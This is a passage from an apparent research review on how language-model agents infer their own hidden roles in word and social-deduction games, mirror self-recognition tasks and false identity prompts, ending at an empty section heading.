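A prompt might also strengthen an agent's first guess by repeating it. In CK-Arena, Xu and colleagues give each agent its own identity analysis from the previous round. An agent that wrote "I am probably a civilian" after a few vague clues will read that conclusion again before its next turn and may treat it as established. However, repetition doesn't necessarily cause role fixation, since the agents in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* also saw their earlier judgments, and some still revised their conclusions about their own roles.

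### Why win rates don't measure self-knowledge

An undercover player can win without knowing its role. Suppose its word is "crayon", but it believes it is a civilian and says that people draw with the object. It intends this as an honest, cautious clue, but the description also fits the civilians' word, "marker", so the player survives.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of cautious play, although for a different purpose. They ran games in which Qwen2.5-72b always had to give vague clues, always had to give specific ones, or could choose freely. The agent that was always vague could play without identifying its role, yet when it was undercover it won nearly as often as the agent that chose freely.

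| Clues from Qwen2.5-72b | Win rate as civilian | Win rate as undercover |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 68.5% | 36.4% |
| Always vague | 51.7% | 35.7% |
| Always specific | 66.4% | 19.6% |

Knowing one's role should still be useful, because specific clues worked better for civilians and vague ones for undercover players. The agent that was free to choose how specific to be did at least as well in each role as the better fixed strategy. It may have worked out its role and adapted its clues. But the prompt includes advice to begin with vague clues and become more specific, and an agent that followed this advice in both roles might have had similar results.

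In Chen and colleagues' games, GPT-4 won 27% of the time as the undercover player, compared with 26% for Yi-34B-Chat and 25% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If GPT-4 really was the only one of the three that could recognise its role, that ability hardly affected how often it won.

The contrast is even sharper in *MAgIC*, where GPT-3.5-turbo has the lowest self-awareness score and the highest deception score. Across the eight models, the two scores have only a weak rank correlation, about 0.2 (1 would mean they rank the models in the same order). Both scores include Chameleon, so they don't measure Undercover alone, but they don't support treating success at hiding as a sign of self-knowledge.

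A win rate also depends on the opponents. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo play the civilians because they expected almost no other model to beat GPT-4 civilians. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, by contrast, spies lost only 7 of 100 games with the simplest prompts. The researchers describe the votes in those games as essentially random. Civilians voted for the wrong player 66.7% of the time, the rate expected if they had chosen randomly among the other three players. The highest impostor win rate that Fu reports, 69.0%, is also not far from the 75% expected if one vote removed a player at random and decided the game.

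A player can also work out its role correctly and still lose. In one CK-Arena game, a human player whose word was "shark" guessed from the earlier clues that the civilians had "whale". To blend in, the player described an animal that lives in the sea and breathes through its lungs. This is not true of sharks, so the automated judge eliminated the player for breaking the rules.

Mirakhor found a similar problem in Among Us. Ratings based on wins reflected how well crewmates detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' skill at deception at all. Win rates are also a poor way to compare how well short-reasoning and long-reasoning models work out their own roles. In CK-Arena, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro rated below ordinary models from the same families, but the ratings don't show whether they were worse at working out their roles.

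### What the transcripts can show

When an agent writes that it is probably undercover, as GPT-4 did in the kangaroo example, the transcript shows its conclusion and stated reasons. An agent that writes nothing about its role may still have worked it out, since the standard voting prompt of Chen and colleagues tells agents to output only their vote. Their printed examples come from a version that also asks for step-by-step reasoning.

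Written reasoning can also reveal a different cause of error, which is losing track of who gave which clue. In another of their examples, AgentLM-7B was a civilian with the word "Moon", while the undercover player had "Sun" and described its object as big and hot. AgentLM-7B misattributed this player's clues and credited its own clue, "It's a celestial body", to someone else. It then voted for a player who had described a natural satellite, which fits the Moon. An agent that doesn't know which clue is its own can't compare its position with anyone else's, whatever it assumes about its role.

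Clues and votes are much harder to interpret without the reasoning behind them. In a CK-Arena game, GPT-5 was the last undercover player and had the word "crayon". Three civilians described an object with liquid ink that writes on glass and is popular for signs and posters. GPT-5 said the object's tip gets blunt with use and leaves strong, vivid colour on the page, and the others voted it out.

GPT-5 should have inferred from the liquid ink that the others had a different word. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to realise it was undercover or run out of features common to both objects. It could also have been trying to hide, since a marker's tip wears down too and "vivid color" echoes an earlier clue about bold colours. The clue alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

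Votes can be equally misleading about whether a player knew its role. In a game with "surfboard" and "paddleboard", both undercover players voted for the same civilian in the first round, and the civilian was eliminated. The two may have known their roles and coordinated, but the first clues were so broad that an undercover player that thought it was a civilian could have cast the same vote.

The beliefs decoded by Sobotka and colleagues suggest that even an agent's clear statement about its role may not match what it has worked out internally. Comparing models is also difficult for a more basic reason, which is that agents in played games don't all see the same evidence. One agent may hear three revealing clues while another hears three that fit either word, and an agent's own clues affect what the other players say next. Two models can therefore differ in self-role accuracy because their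 games differed in difficulty. To rule this out, researchers have to give every model the same finished transcript.

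## Tests in which the role is withheld and the transcript is fixed

In Find the Spy, the word-game task in SocialMaze, all models read the same finished games. They named themselves as the odd player almost as accurately as they named anyone else, which they could not have done if they had always assumed they were civilians.

### How Find the Spy works

Xu and colleagues built games with four players and three rounds of clues. They gave three players the same word and the fourth, the spy, a related word. For each player, they picked one of five language models at random to write all of that player's clues. The model being tested reads the whole transcript as player 1, who is sometimes the spy. It receives player 1's word but not player 1's role, and it answers with the number of the player it picks as the spy.

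The test set has 500 games. Player 1 is undercover in 125 of them and a civilian in 375, which matches the one-in-four chance in a real game. Twelve models read each game five times.

In one published game, player 1 has the word "lake" and the others have "ocean". Player 1 describes water surrounded by land, then a place for fishing and kayaking, then a mirror for the sky. The other players mention marine life, tides, sailors navigating by the stars and the planet's climate.

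Three of the four models whose answers appear in the study solved this game. o1 compared the four sets of clues and named player 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro suspected after the first round that it was the spy and checked this against the next two rounds. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same conclusion, objected that it "can't be right", reread the clues and then accepted it.

o3-mini started from the assumption that the three matching players all had "lake". It noticed that players 2 and 4 were both plainly describing an ocean, but it could blame only one of them. It chose player 4, whose clues about climate and trade seemed the most oceanic, and it excused player 3 on the grounds that sailors also cross the Great Lakes. An agent that leaves itself off the list of suspects has to reason in this way.

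### Accuracy as undercover and as civilian

Overall accuracy in this task is weak evidence of whether models regularly make o3-mini's mistake, because an agent that always assumed it was a civilian but otherwise played perfectly would get 75% of the games right. Only o1 (78.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.6%) scored higher. For the other ten models, the evidence comes from splitting the games by player 1's role.

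| Model | Reasoning | Accuracy when undercover | Accuracy when civilian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Long | 76.0% | 79.2% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 73.6% | 77.6% | 4.0 |
| o3-mini | Long | 72.0% | 74.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 68.0% | 70.9% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | Short | 66.4% | 70.1% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Short | 59.2% | 61.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Short | 57.6% | 60.8% | 3.2 |
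| DeepSeek-V3 | Short | 56.0% | 59.5% | 3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Long | 48.0% | 50.9% | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Short | 46.4% | 49.7% | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 | Short | 43.2% | 45.9% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 35.2% | 37.9% | 2.7 |

An agent that always believed it was a civilian would score 0% in the undercover games. The lowest score was 35.2%, above the 25% expected from random guessing, so no model in this test showed the strong form of default-role bias. The lake game was also not typical of o3-mini, which identified its role correctly in 72% of its undercover games.

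The gaps are small. GPT-4o's gap of 3.7 points equals about five of the 125 undercover games. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points for each undercover score and 4 to 5 points for each civilian score, so no single model's gap is distinguishable from zero.

Long reasoning doesn't change the gap either. It averages 3.1 points for both the short-reasoning and the long-reasoning models.

Most of the errors seem to come from misreading clues. In one game, player 3 had the word "cookie" and everyone else had "cake". Llama-3.1-8B, a civilian, noticed that player 3's clues were distinct but accused player 4, suggesting that player 4's word might be "birthday" or "party".

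### How large a default could remain

A weaker bias could still explain the small gap. Suppose that in a share *d* of games a model rules itself out before weighing the clues, and that in the remaining games its role makes no difference to its accuracy. As the undercover player, it gets every game in that share wrong. As a civilian it loses nothing, because it was right to rule itself out. Then:

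accuracy when undercover = (1 − *d*) × accuracy when civilian

*d* = 1 − (accuracy when undercover ÷ accuracy when civilian)

For GPT-4o, *d* is 1 − 66.4 ÷ 70.1, or about 5%. Across the twelve models it ranges from 3.6% for o3-mini to 7.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. If these assumptions hold, a model treats itself as a civilian regardless of the evidence in about one game in twenty.

Ruling itself out should help a civilian, because it removes one wrong answer. If it does help, the estimate is a little too high. If GPT-4o's wrong guesses would otherwise be spread evenly over the other players, its figure falls from 5.3% to 4.8%.

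It matters more whether an unbiased reader would do equally well in both roles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the undercover games are harder because the reader has a different word from everyone else. If so, bias may not be needed to explain the gap. However, the illustrative probabilities used earlier imply that the undercover games are easier. After one round, an ideal reader asked to name the odd player would be right 65% of the time when undercover and 59% when a civilian. The undercover reader can pick up mismatches from three players, while the civilian has to identify one player from that player's clue alone. If GPT-4o should also have done about 5 points better when undercover, its *d* would be about 12%.

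Sampling error widens the range again. The margin of error on the difference between GPT-4o's two scores is about 9.5 points, so its true gap could be as large as 13 points. That would put *d* at about 19% under the original assumptions, or about 25% if an unbiased reader would do better when undercover. There may also be no bias.

The researchers tested ten computer science graduate students, most of them fairly good at social deduction games. The students averaged 84.4%, higher than every model, but the published figure combines both roles. Human results split by role would help establish what score to expect from an unbiased reader.

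The reader is also always player 1, so a model that tended to avoid giving the first option as its answer would produce the same gap without any assumption about itself. To check this, researchers could give the same transcripts to a reader who isn't one of the players. They could also count how often civilians wrongly accuse themselves. GPT-4o made about 112 errors in its civilian games, and roughly a third of them should have been "Player 1" if it was as likely to name itself as any other player.

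### The gaps are unusually alike

All twelve gaps fall within a surprisingly narrow range, from 2.7 to 4.0 points. They typically lie about 0.4 points from their average, but would lie about 5 points from it if each gap varied independently by chance.

Using the same 500 games for every model can't explain much of the similarity. An unusually hard set of undercover games would lower all their scores, but overall accuracy ranges from 37.2% to 78.4%, so the models must fail on different games. Averaging five runs also reduces the variation, though at best to about 2 points.

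Another oddity is that every undercover score corresponds to a whole number of games out of 125 (GPT-4o's 66.4%, for example, is 83 games). Averages over five runs would usually fall between whole numbers. The scores may come from a single run, or someone may have rounded the averages to whole games before calculating the percentages.

Xu and colleagues comment on how small the gaps are but not on how similar they are. Without the answers to individual games, the twelve rows shouldn't count as twelve independent confirmations that the bias is small. This problem matters much less for the case against the strong form, which depends on scores far above zero rather than differences of a few points.

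### Why the results differ from those of played games

The SocialMaze prompt makes it easier for a model to name itself than the voting prompt in LLMARENA, which asked about "the other players". The SocialMaze prompt states that there are four players, that the model is player 1 and that it should answer with a player's number, so its own number is one of the possible answers. The prompt still doesn't help the model much, because it never mentions that the model might be the spy and it gives the model the task of identifying the spy, which the instructions for the clue-writing models describe as the civilians' objective.

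The reader also has nothing to gain or lose in the game. In the version Lyu and colleagues use for training, a model succeeds if its side wins, so an undercover player that has worked out its role should still vote for somebody else. In Find the Spy, the reader is not penalized for naming itself. It sees all three rounds together, so it never has to commit to a role after one vague clue and then reconsider.

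A model can solve the puzzle without using its own word, by comparing the four sets of clues and reporting the number of the player whose clues don't fit. o1's printed answer to the lake game seems to take this approach, since it discusses player 1 in the third person throughout. o3-mini, which got the game wrong, started from "my word". Two answers are too few to establish that this difference matters, and DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned in the first person but eventually reached the right answer. Still, success in Find the Spy may partly reflect skill at finding the odd one out among four players, which requires little reasoning about oneself.

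Finally, the transcripts contain clearer evidence than many played games do. The researchers selected games that people could solve, and the clue-writing models may not have hidden very well. In the lake game, player 1 kept describing a lake for three rounds while everyone else described an ocean.

Find the Spy therefore shows that models can name themselves as the odd player when the evidence is good and the question allows that answer, but not how often they would do so during play. Researchers could test this by stopping a game just before the vote, asking the undercover player who the odd player is, and giving the same transcript and question to a fresh copy of the model.

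### Whether the name of the role matters

An agent might also resist a conclusion about its role because it dislikes the role's name. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, which uses Undercover to study whether models learn from earlier games, replaces "undercover" and "civilian" with "difference" and "normal" in its instructions. The researchers explain that models "often refuse" to acknowledge being undercover, which they attribute to the role's negative connotations conflicting with the models' values.

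Their evidence is two excerpts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In both, the model has the word "milk" while the other players seem to be describing soy milk. In the version that uses the name "undercover", four other players have given clues, and the reasoning raises the possibility that the model is the undercover agent. With the earlier illustrative probabilities, four clues that all fit badly would make it about 98% likely that the model is the undercover agent.

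DeepSeek-R1 then abandons the correct answer. It reasons that the other civilians should have "milk" too, finds their clues inconsistent with that, and considers whether its own word is really "soy milk". It then suggests that the undercover player is among the others and is trying to confuse it. It concludes that, as a civilian, it should point out the other players' anomalies.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is much shorter with the neutral name. The model notes that the other players' descriptions point to soy milk, concludes that it may be "the Different One", and plans to make its next statement fit soy milk.

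This is one excerpt for each name, not a measured effect. The study doesn't report how often either response occurred or give a figure for "often refuse". Its win rates all come from games with the neutral names, so they can't show whether the names made a difference. A model's reasoning can vary between runs of the same prompt, so two excerpts could differ this much by chance.

In the first excerpt, DeepSeek-R1 gets stuck because it assumes that its own word is the civilians' word, just as o3-mini did with "lake". This default-role bias could happen whatever the roles were called, so the name may not be the main problem.

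Find the Spy also gives some reason to doubt that the role's name has a large effect. Although "spy" is an unflattering word, DeepSeek-R1 correctly named itself in 68.0% of its undercover games, compared with 70.9% accuracy when it was a civilian. Outright refusals must also have been rare, because on average only 1.0% of the models' answers lacked a readable choice. GPT-4 also called itself undercover in the kangaroo game described earlier. Still, a model may find it easier to answer "Player 1" than to write "I am the undercover" and then plan to deceive the others, so the name could matter more in a played game.

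A proper test would run the same transcripts many times under both sets of names. It could also swap the names, so that the majority were called "undercover" and the odd player "civilian". A model that avoids unpleasant names would then be too quick to decide that it was the odd player, while one that simply assumes it belongs to the majority would still make that mistake when it was the odd player.

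*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* compares models with people on Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a word by asking yes-or-no questions. Eight people played 20 rounds each, and all of them finished with higher cumulative scores than Claude, the best of the models. The comparison didn't include Undercover, so it can't show whether people also resist being called undercover.

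The researchers gave models a human-written strategy for Undercover. Over 32 games in each condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wins rose from 4 to 11, DeepSeek-V3's from 8 to 13 and GPT-4o's from 5 to 6. The strategy includes a rule for recognising one's own role, but the basic game instructions already contained that rule. It also recommends giving cautious clues and guessing the opposing word, either of which could have produced the extra wins.

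## Self-identification tests outside role games

In Undercover, an agent has to work out its own role, which also determines its side and its goal. Other studies test whether agents can identify simpler facts about themselves, such as the colour of their body, the company whose model they run on, or which messages in a conversation are their own. If agents make similar mistakes in these tests, the games can't be the only cause.

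### Finding one's own colour in a mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall* (2026), Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues had vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, control a simulated robot. The robot sees the room in front of it but not its own body. It has to find a mirror, work out its own colour from the reflection and walk to the matching one of three cubes within 100 steps. A random guess is right a third of the time.

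One version of the test removes the mirror, so the agent has no evidence of its colour. Another keeps the mirror but begins the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) with a false statement such as "You are a red robot". This version is the closest parallel to an override case. Eight models played 21 runs of each version.

| Model | Correct with a mirror | Correct without a mirror | Correct with a mirror and a false statement | Runs finished with the false statement |
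|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Across all eight models, removing the mirror cut correct runs from 89 to 31 out of 168, so most of the successes depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly in 11 runs without a mirror. A model that was only guessing would do that well about 6% of the time, so it is not very surprising that the best of eight models did.

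The researchers also recorded the colours that each agent claimed as its own during a run. Without a mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed a colour in every run and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20 of 21. Claude named its true colour at least once in 16 of its runs, presumably because it tried several. Naming the right colour once therefore doesn't show that an agent has worked it out.

### What the false statement changed

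The false statement reduced Claude's correct runs from 19 to 3. Claude named its true colour in only 6 runs, although the mirror came into view in every run, for an average of 37 steps compared with 22 without the false statement. Claude could usually interpret the mirror without the false statement, so the statement is the likely cause of the drop.

Claude went to the wrong cube in 17 of the 20 runs it finished, compared with about 13 expected from random guessing. It probably often followed the statement, but Ziliotto and colleagues don't report how many of those 17 cubes had the false colour.

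The other seven models, by contrast, chose correctly about as often with the false statement (53 of the 85 runs they finished, or 62%) as without it (70 of 109, or 64%). Their total score fell mainly because they ran out of steps more often before choosing a cube. They may have noticed the conflict and been unable to resolve it, although an agent that chooses only when it is sure would also stay accurate while finishing fewer runs.

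For a measure closer to role fixation, the researchers counted the runs in which an agent named a wrong colour before seeing the mirror, and checked whether it ever named the right one afterwards. The false statement raised the number of these runs from 14 to 61. Agents later named the right colour in 42 of the 61, but Claude did so in only 1 of its 8.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its true colour at some point in 20 of the 21 runs with a false statement, but it reached the matching cube in only 7. Scoring only the final choice would count the other 14 runs as failures of self-identification, though in some of them the agent had probably identified itself correctly and failed at a later step.

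In every version with cubes, the instructions also told the agent to identify its body colour "using mirror evidence", so an agent that kept the stated colour was disregarding the method it had been given. A game that displays a role may give no such hint about which source to trust. Each model had only 21 runs per version, so a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Claude's fall is far too large to be chance, but most of the other models' changes could be.

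### Telling oneself from others

Another version adds one to six other robots, which may be the same colour as the agent. The agent can identify its own reflection by moving and watching which one moves with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 15 of 21 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 14 each, and Gemma4 26B in 4.

Ziliotto and colleagues write that weaker agents frequently mistook their own reflection for another robot, but they don't report how often this happened. An undercover player makes a similar mistake when it notices an odd word and attributes it to someone else. Other robots didn't always make the task harder, since Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only 9 runs when it was alone.

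An agent can also fail a mirror test without any wrong assumption about itself. In *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to move its hand to a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. The best of 18 models reached the mark in 17% of runs, compared with 100% for people. At the easiest of the four levels, the agent is told that there is a mirror and given a step-by-step way to reason about it. Models still did far worse than people at this level, so many of their failures probably come from misjudging positions and movements in the image.

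### Models told that they are another model

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of a false statement about an agent's model family. They used models from four families (Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen) and asked each model 20 times per condition which family it belonged to.

| Label in the prompt | Answers | Named the true family | Repeated the false label |
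|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 28 (35%) | – |
| A false family | 240 | 26 (11%) | 186 (78%) |

The models almost always accepted the label, but a model can reject a false label only if it can identify its true family. Without a label, these models named the right family only about a third of the time. The researchers scored strictly, counting Gemma's answer of "Gemini", another Google model, as wrong. Even if all 20 of Gemma's answers were "Gemini", the other three models were right in only 28 of 60.

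Comparing the two conditions gives a rough limit on how often the false label replaced a correct answer. The share of correct answers fell by 24 percentage points, from 35% to 11%, and 78% of answers repeated the label. If a false label never helps a model name its true family, at most 24 of those 78 points would have been correct without the label. In the remaining 54 or more, the model would have been wrong or unsure anyway, and repeating the label was a reasonable guess.

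The question was also ambiguous because the researchers asked it under the prompts of their group games, which begin with a line such as "You are agent_3, a Gpt agent". A model that answers "GPT" may be correctly reporting its identity in the game.

In those games, 9 to 25 agents voted for a leader or for an agent to remove. They tended to side with agents that shared their label, even when the labels were false or when Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral. Agents have no true colour, so they can act on a label without believing anything false about themselves.

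Models sometimes contradict a false label. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The instruction usually worked, but one answer was "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI". A better test would first select models that reliably name their own family without a label, then give the false label only to them.

A model could in principle find evidence of its identity in its own writing. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models identify text from their own family more accurately than text from other families. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), some models trained as assistants can recognise their own text from a sentence or two. *Know Thyself?* (2025), by contrast, asked models which of ten systems had written a passage and found accuracy close to the 10% expected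 from guessing.

*Know Thyself?* also reports a pattern much like default-role bias. Most models rarely identified themselves as the author of a passage and usually guessed one of a few well-known model families. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten was its own. GPT-4.1 made the opposite mistake when choosing among the ten systems and always named itself, so the bias doesn't run in the same direction for every model.

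### An internal signal for one's own messages

The third kind of experiment tests whether a model can tell its own messages in a conversation from other people's. Each message a chat model receives is marked as coming from the system prompt, the user or the model itself. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text under each of these marks and compared the internal activity it produced in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the activity for text marked as the model's own differed clearly from the activity for the other two, which resembled each other. They call this difference the self-index.

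"Own" here refers only to how a text is marked. The model wrote none of the texts, so the self-index measures how a model treats the source that the conversation assigns. A program that assigned the wrong source would mislead the model.

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven of the 25 models recognised messages marked as their own, and all seven had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, this would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The standard for recognition was lenient, because a model only had to answer "you" 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for anyone else's. Qwen3.8-27B passed easily, with a 77% probability of answering "you" for its own messages and at most 7% for others. In a later run, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 24% of its own messages and 5% of the user's.

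To test whether the signal causes recognition, Li and colleagues edited it in six models. When they replaced the signal in a model's own message with the values from the user's version, the model identified the message as its own at most 7% of the time. When they put the model's own signal into a user's message, every model identified that message as its own more often, though the increase was small for GLM-5.3-Flash. The edits barely affected the models' simple arithmetic.

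One of their tests does require a model to infer a role. In a number-guessing game, one player, the setter, chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. A message states that whoever wrote it is the setter, and the model then has to act without being asked who wrote it. The model should tell the other player to go ahead if it wrote the message, and guess if the user wrote it.

In a check of eight games, four of the six models chose the right role every time. The other two, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, acted as the setter in nearly every game, including when the user was the setter. They behaved as though they had a default role, although both could recognise some of their own messages when asked directly. Eight games are too few to explain this behaviour.

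Editing the signal could also change the role a model took. Under one version of the rules, removing it switched gpt-oss-120b from setter to guesser in all 100 games. The same edit changed nothing in Qwen3.8-27B without written reasoning, so models probably don't rely only on this signal to identify their role.

A weak self-index could explain why a player in Undercover loses track of which clues are its own, as AgentLM-7B did when it credited its clue about the Moon to someone else. This explanation applies only if the program running the game stores the player's earlier clues as the model's own messages. In Find the Spy, other models wrote player 1's clues, so the model reading them has to rely on the player numbers.

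A player can also know which clues are its own without knowing what they imply. A player holding "soy milk" may remember every clue correctly and still assume that the other three players are mistaken. A model can also recognise that a false role came from the system prompt and believe it anyway. Li and colleagues didn't test either situation, and nobody has compared the strength of the self-index with self-role accuracy in a game like Undercover.

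### Whether the agents could have corrected themselves

A clear view of the mirror is enough to identify the robot's colour, but not every agent had one. With the false statement, Gemma4 31B did not have the mirror in view at any point in 9 of its 21 runs. Ministral 3 14B had it in view in every run, but had rarely succeeded even without the statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest case of an agent failing to correct itself, because it saw the mirror in every run and had shown that it could use the mirror.

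The prompts that gave models a false family label contained nothing to contradict it, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, which was often not enough. Their answers can't be compared directly with failures in a game where other players' statements rule out the displayed role.

In the number-guessing game, a single message was enough for the model to identify its role, if it could tell who had sent the message. Players in Undercover rarely get such decisive evidence, especially after only one round.

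## Proposed causes and the remedies that test them

Researchers have offered several explanations for why agents misjudge their own roles, mostly when commenting on patterns in scores. Four are specific enough to check: an agent may be too sure of the role it started with, make poor use of what other players say, never consider itself a suspect, or reason too briefly. Remedies can test these explanations, because a remedy aimed at the real cause should raise self-role accuracy.

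Most of the evidence comes from Hidden Role Deduction, the SocialMaze task with false role labels. Xu and colleagues used six players. Three are Investigators, who always tell the truth, and one is a Criminal, who may lie. The other two are shown false roles. The Rumormonger is shown the role of Investigator, but its statements are true half the time, and the Lunatic is shown the role of Criminal. In each of three rounds, every player says whether some other player is the Criminal. The tested model reads the transcript as player 1, then names the Criminal and its own true role. It has each of the four roles in a quarter of the cases, so half are override cases, in which its displayed role is false.

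### Overconfident role fixation

Xu and colleagues conclude that short-reasoning models have a "profound lack of capacity for self-doubt". They base this on how rarely the models rejected a false displayed role. GPT-4o, for example, named its true role in 88% of its cases as an Investigator but only 12% as a Rumormonger. The study didn't measure how sure the models were, so these scores don't show that overconfidence caused the errors.

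Some results suggest that the models weren't especially sure. Short-reasoning models also missed their own role in 10% to 25% of cases where the displayed role was true and they only had to repeat it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to hedging, such as refusing to commit to a single role. Under strict scoring, which accepts only one role as an answer, Llama-3.1-8B identified its own role 32.4% of the time and Phi-4 did so 39.8% of the time. A program that always repeated the displayed role would have scored 50%.

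Role fixation also predicts that a model will often find the Criminal and still get its own role wrong. Xu and colleagues report that this is the most common error, at about 32% of all cases on average, compared with 14% for the opposite error and 8% for getting both answers wrong. These figures don't fit their other results. The twelve models found the Criminal in 59.8% of cases on average and got both answers right in 39.7%, so they found the Criminal but missed their own role in only about 20% of cases, and no model exceeded 28%.

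The published scores allow a full breakdown for three models.

| Model | Both right | Only the Criminal right | Only own role right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.4% | 25.8% | 17.0% | 41.8% |
| Phi-4 | 20.4% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.4% | 15.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

All three models were more likely to get only their own role wrong than to get only the Criminal wrong, as role fixation predicts. But the two small models most often got both wrong, so much of their difficulty may be with the puzzle as a whole.

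In one published Lunatic case, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o all correctly named another player as the Criminal but did not revise their own role. The game has only one Criminal, so their first answer implied that the Criminal role shown in their prompts was false. Overconfidence in that role would have led them to name themselves. They may instead have answered the question about their own role from the prompt, without checking it against their first answer. The behavior is still role fixation, but it seems to come from this missing check more than from overconfidence.

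### Poor use of the interaction history

Xu and colleagues also suggest that models differ in how well they combine new statements with earlier ones. They measured accuracy after each round for finding the Criminal, but not for the model's own role. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

| Model | Reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long | 43.3% | 74.3% | 87.6% |
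| DeepSeek-R1 | Long | 44.3% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| o1 | Long | 42.5% | 67.5% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | Long | 45.8% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 39.5% | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Short | 37.6% | 46.7% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Short | 22.4% | 33.6% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 31.4% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

The first-round scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could score 35% without reading any statements. It would name itself whenever its displayed role is Criminal, which is right half the time, and otherwise guess among the other five players, which is right a fifth of the time. GPT-4o's score of 39.5%, with a margin of error of about 4 points, is barely distinguishable from this.

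GPT-4o improved in the second round but gained almost nothing in the third, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained another 13 points in the third. This would be expected if GPT-4o made poor use of later evidence. But accepting the displayed role could also limit a model's accuracy. A model that always accepted that it was the Criminal when the prompt said so would accuse itself in every Lunatic case, and could find the Criminal at most 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6%, so it must have rejected the displayed role in some cases.

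If models misjudged their own role because they failed to use later rounds, the models that gained most from those rounds should also be best at rejecting a false label. DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample. It gained 22.6 points between the first and third rounds, slightly more than o3-mini's 19.6, but recognised that it was a Rumormonger in only 14% of cases, compared with 40% for o3-mini.

Xu and colleagues come closer to testing this cause by separating the override cases in which an Investigator made a statement about player 1 from those in which none did. As the Lunatic, Gemini 2.5 Pro named its own role in 88.0% of cases with such a statement and 45.4% of those without. GPT-4o did so in 28.4% and 11.6%, respectively. Missing evidence therefore explains some of the errors, but GPT-4o usually failed even when a truthful player had contradicted its displayed role.

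GPT-4o may not have overlooked the statement, because nobody tells player 1 which speakers are Investigators, and the model also has to work out whom to believe. If player 1 is the Rumormonger, an Investigator's statement that player 1 is not the Criminal is consistent with the displayed role of Investigator. To identify itself, a Rumormonger needs other evidence, such as discovering that one of its own statements was false.

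SocialMaze lists missing decisive late evidence and giving too much weight to early clues among typical failures. These occurred mainly in its other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper and estimating a product's rating from reviews. In Hidden Role Deduction, the main failure it identifies is finding the Criminal while misjudging one's own role.

### Leaving oneself off the list of suspects

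Every model named itself in at least a third of its undercover games in Find the Spy, which already rules out a complete inability to suspect oneself as the general cause of these misjudgments. The idea that agents never suspect themselves comes mainly from reading their reasoning, as in the "lake" game where o3-mini could only blame another player.

Hidden Role Deduction offers further evidence against this explanation. When the prompt correctly told a model that it was the Criminal, every model accepted the role in about three-quarters of cases or more. Models can evidently describe themselves as the guilty party when the prompt has already done so.

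A model may accept that description and still not treat itself as a suspect. In a case where player 1 really was the Criminal, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own role correctly and then accused player 5, which is the reverse of the Lunatic error. The model seems to have looked for the Criminal among the other players, even though it had already identified itself as the Criminal.

A model could therefore exclude itself when searching for a culprit, even if it can state its own role. The wording of the question could encourage this, as when Chen and colleagues ask which of "the other players" is undercover. An agent that lost track of which messages were its own, perhaps because of a weak self-index, would make similar errors for a different reason.

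*Inferring Latent Intentions* shows how a prompt can separate an agent's vote from its belief about its own role. Its basic voting prompt tells agents that they cannot vote for themselves "even you think you are the spy". This rules out a self-vote but explicitly allows that the agent may be the spy. To test self-exclusion directly, researchers could give agents the same transcripts with each version of the question, then ask them separately for their own role.

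### Too little reasoning

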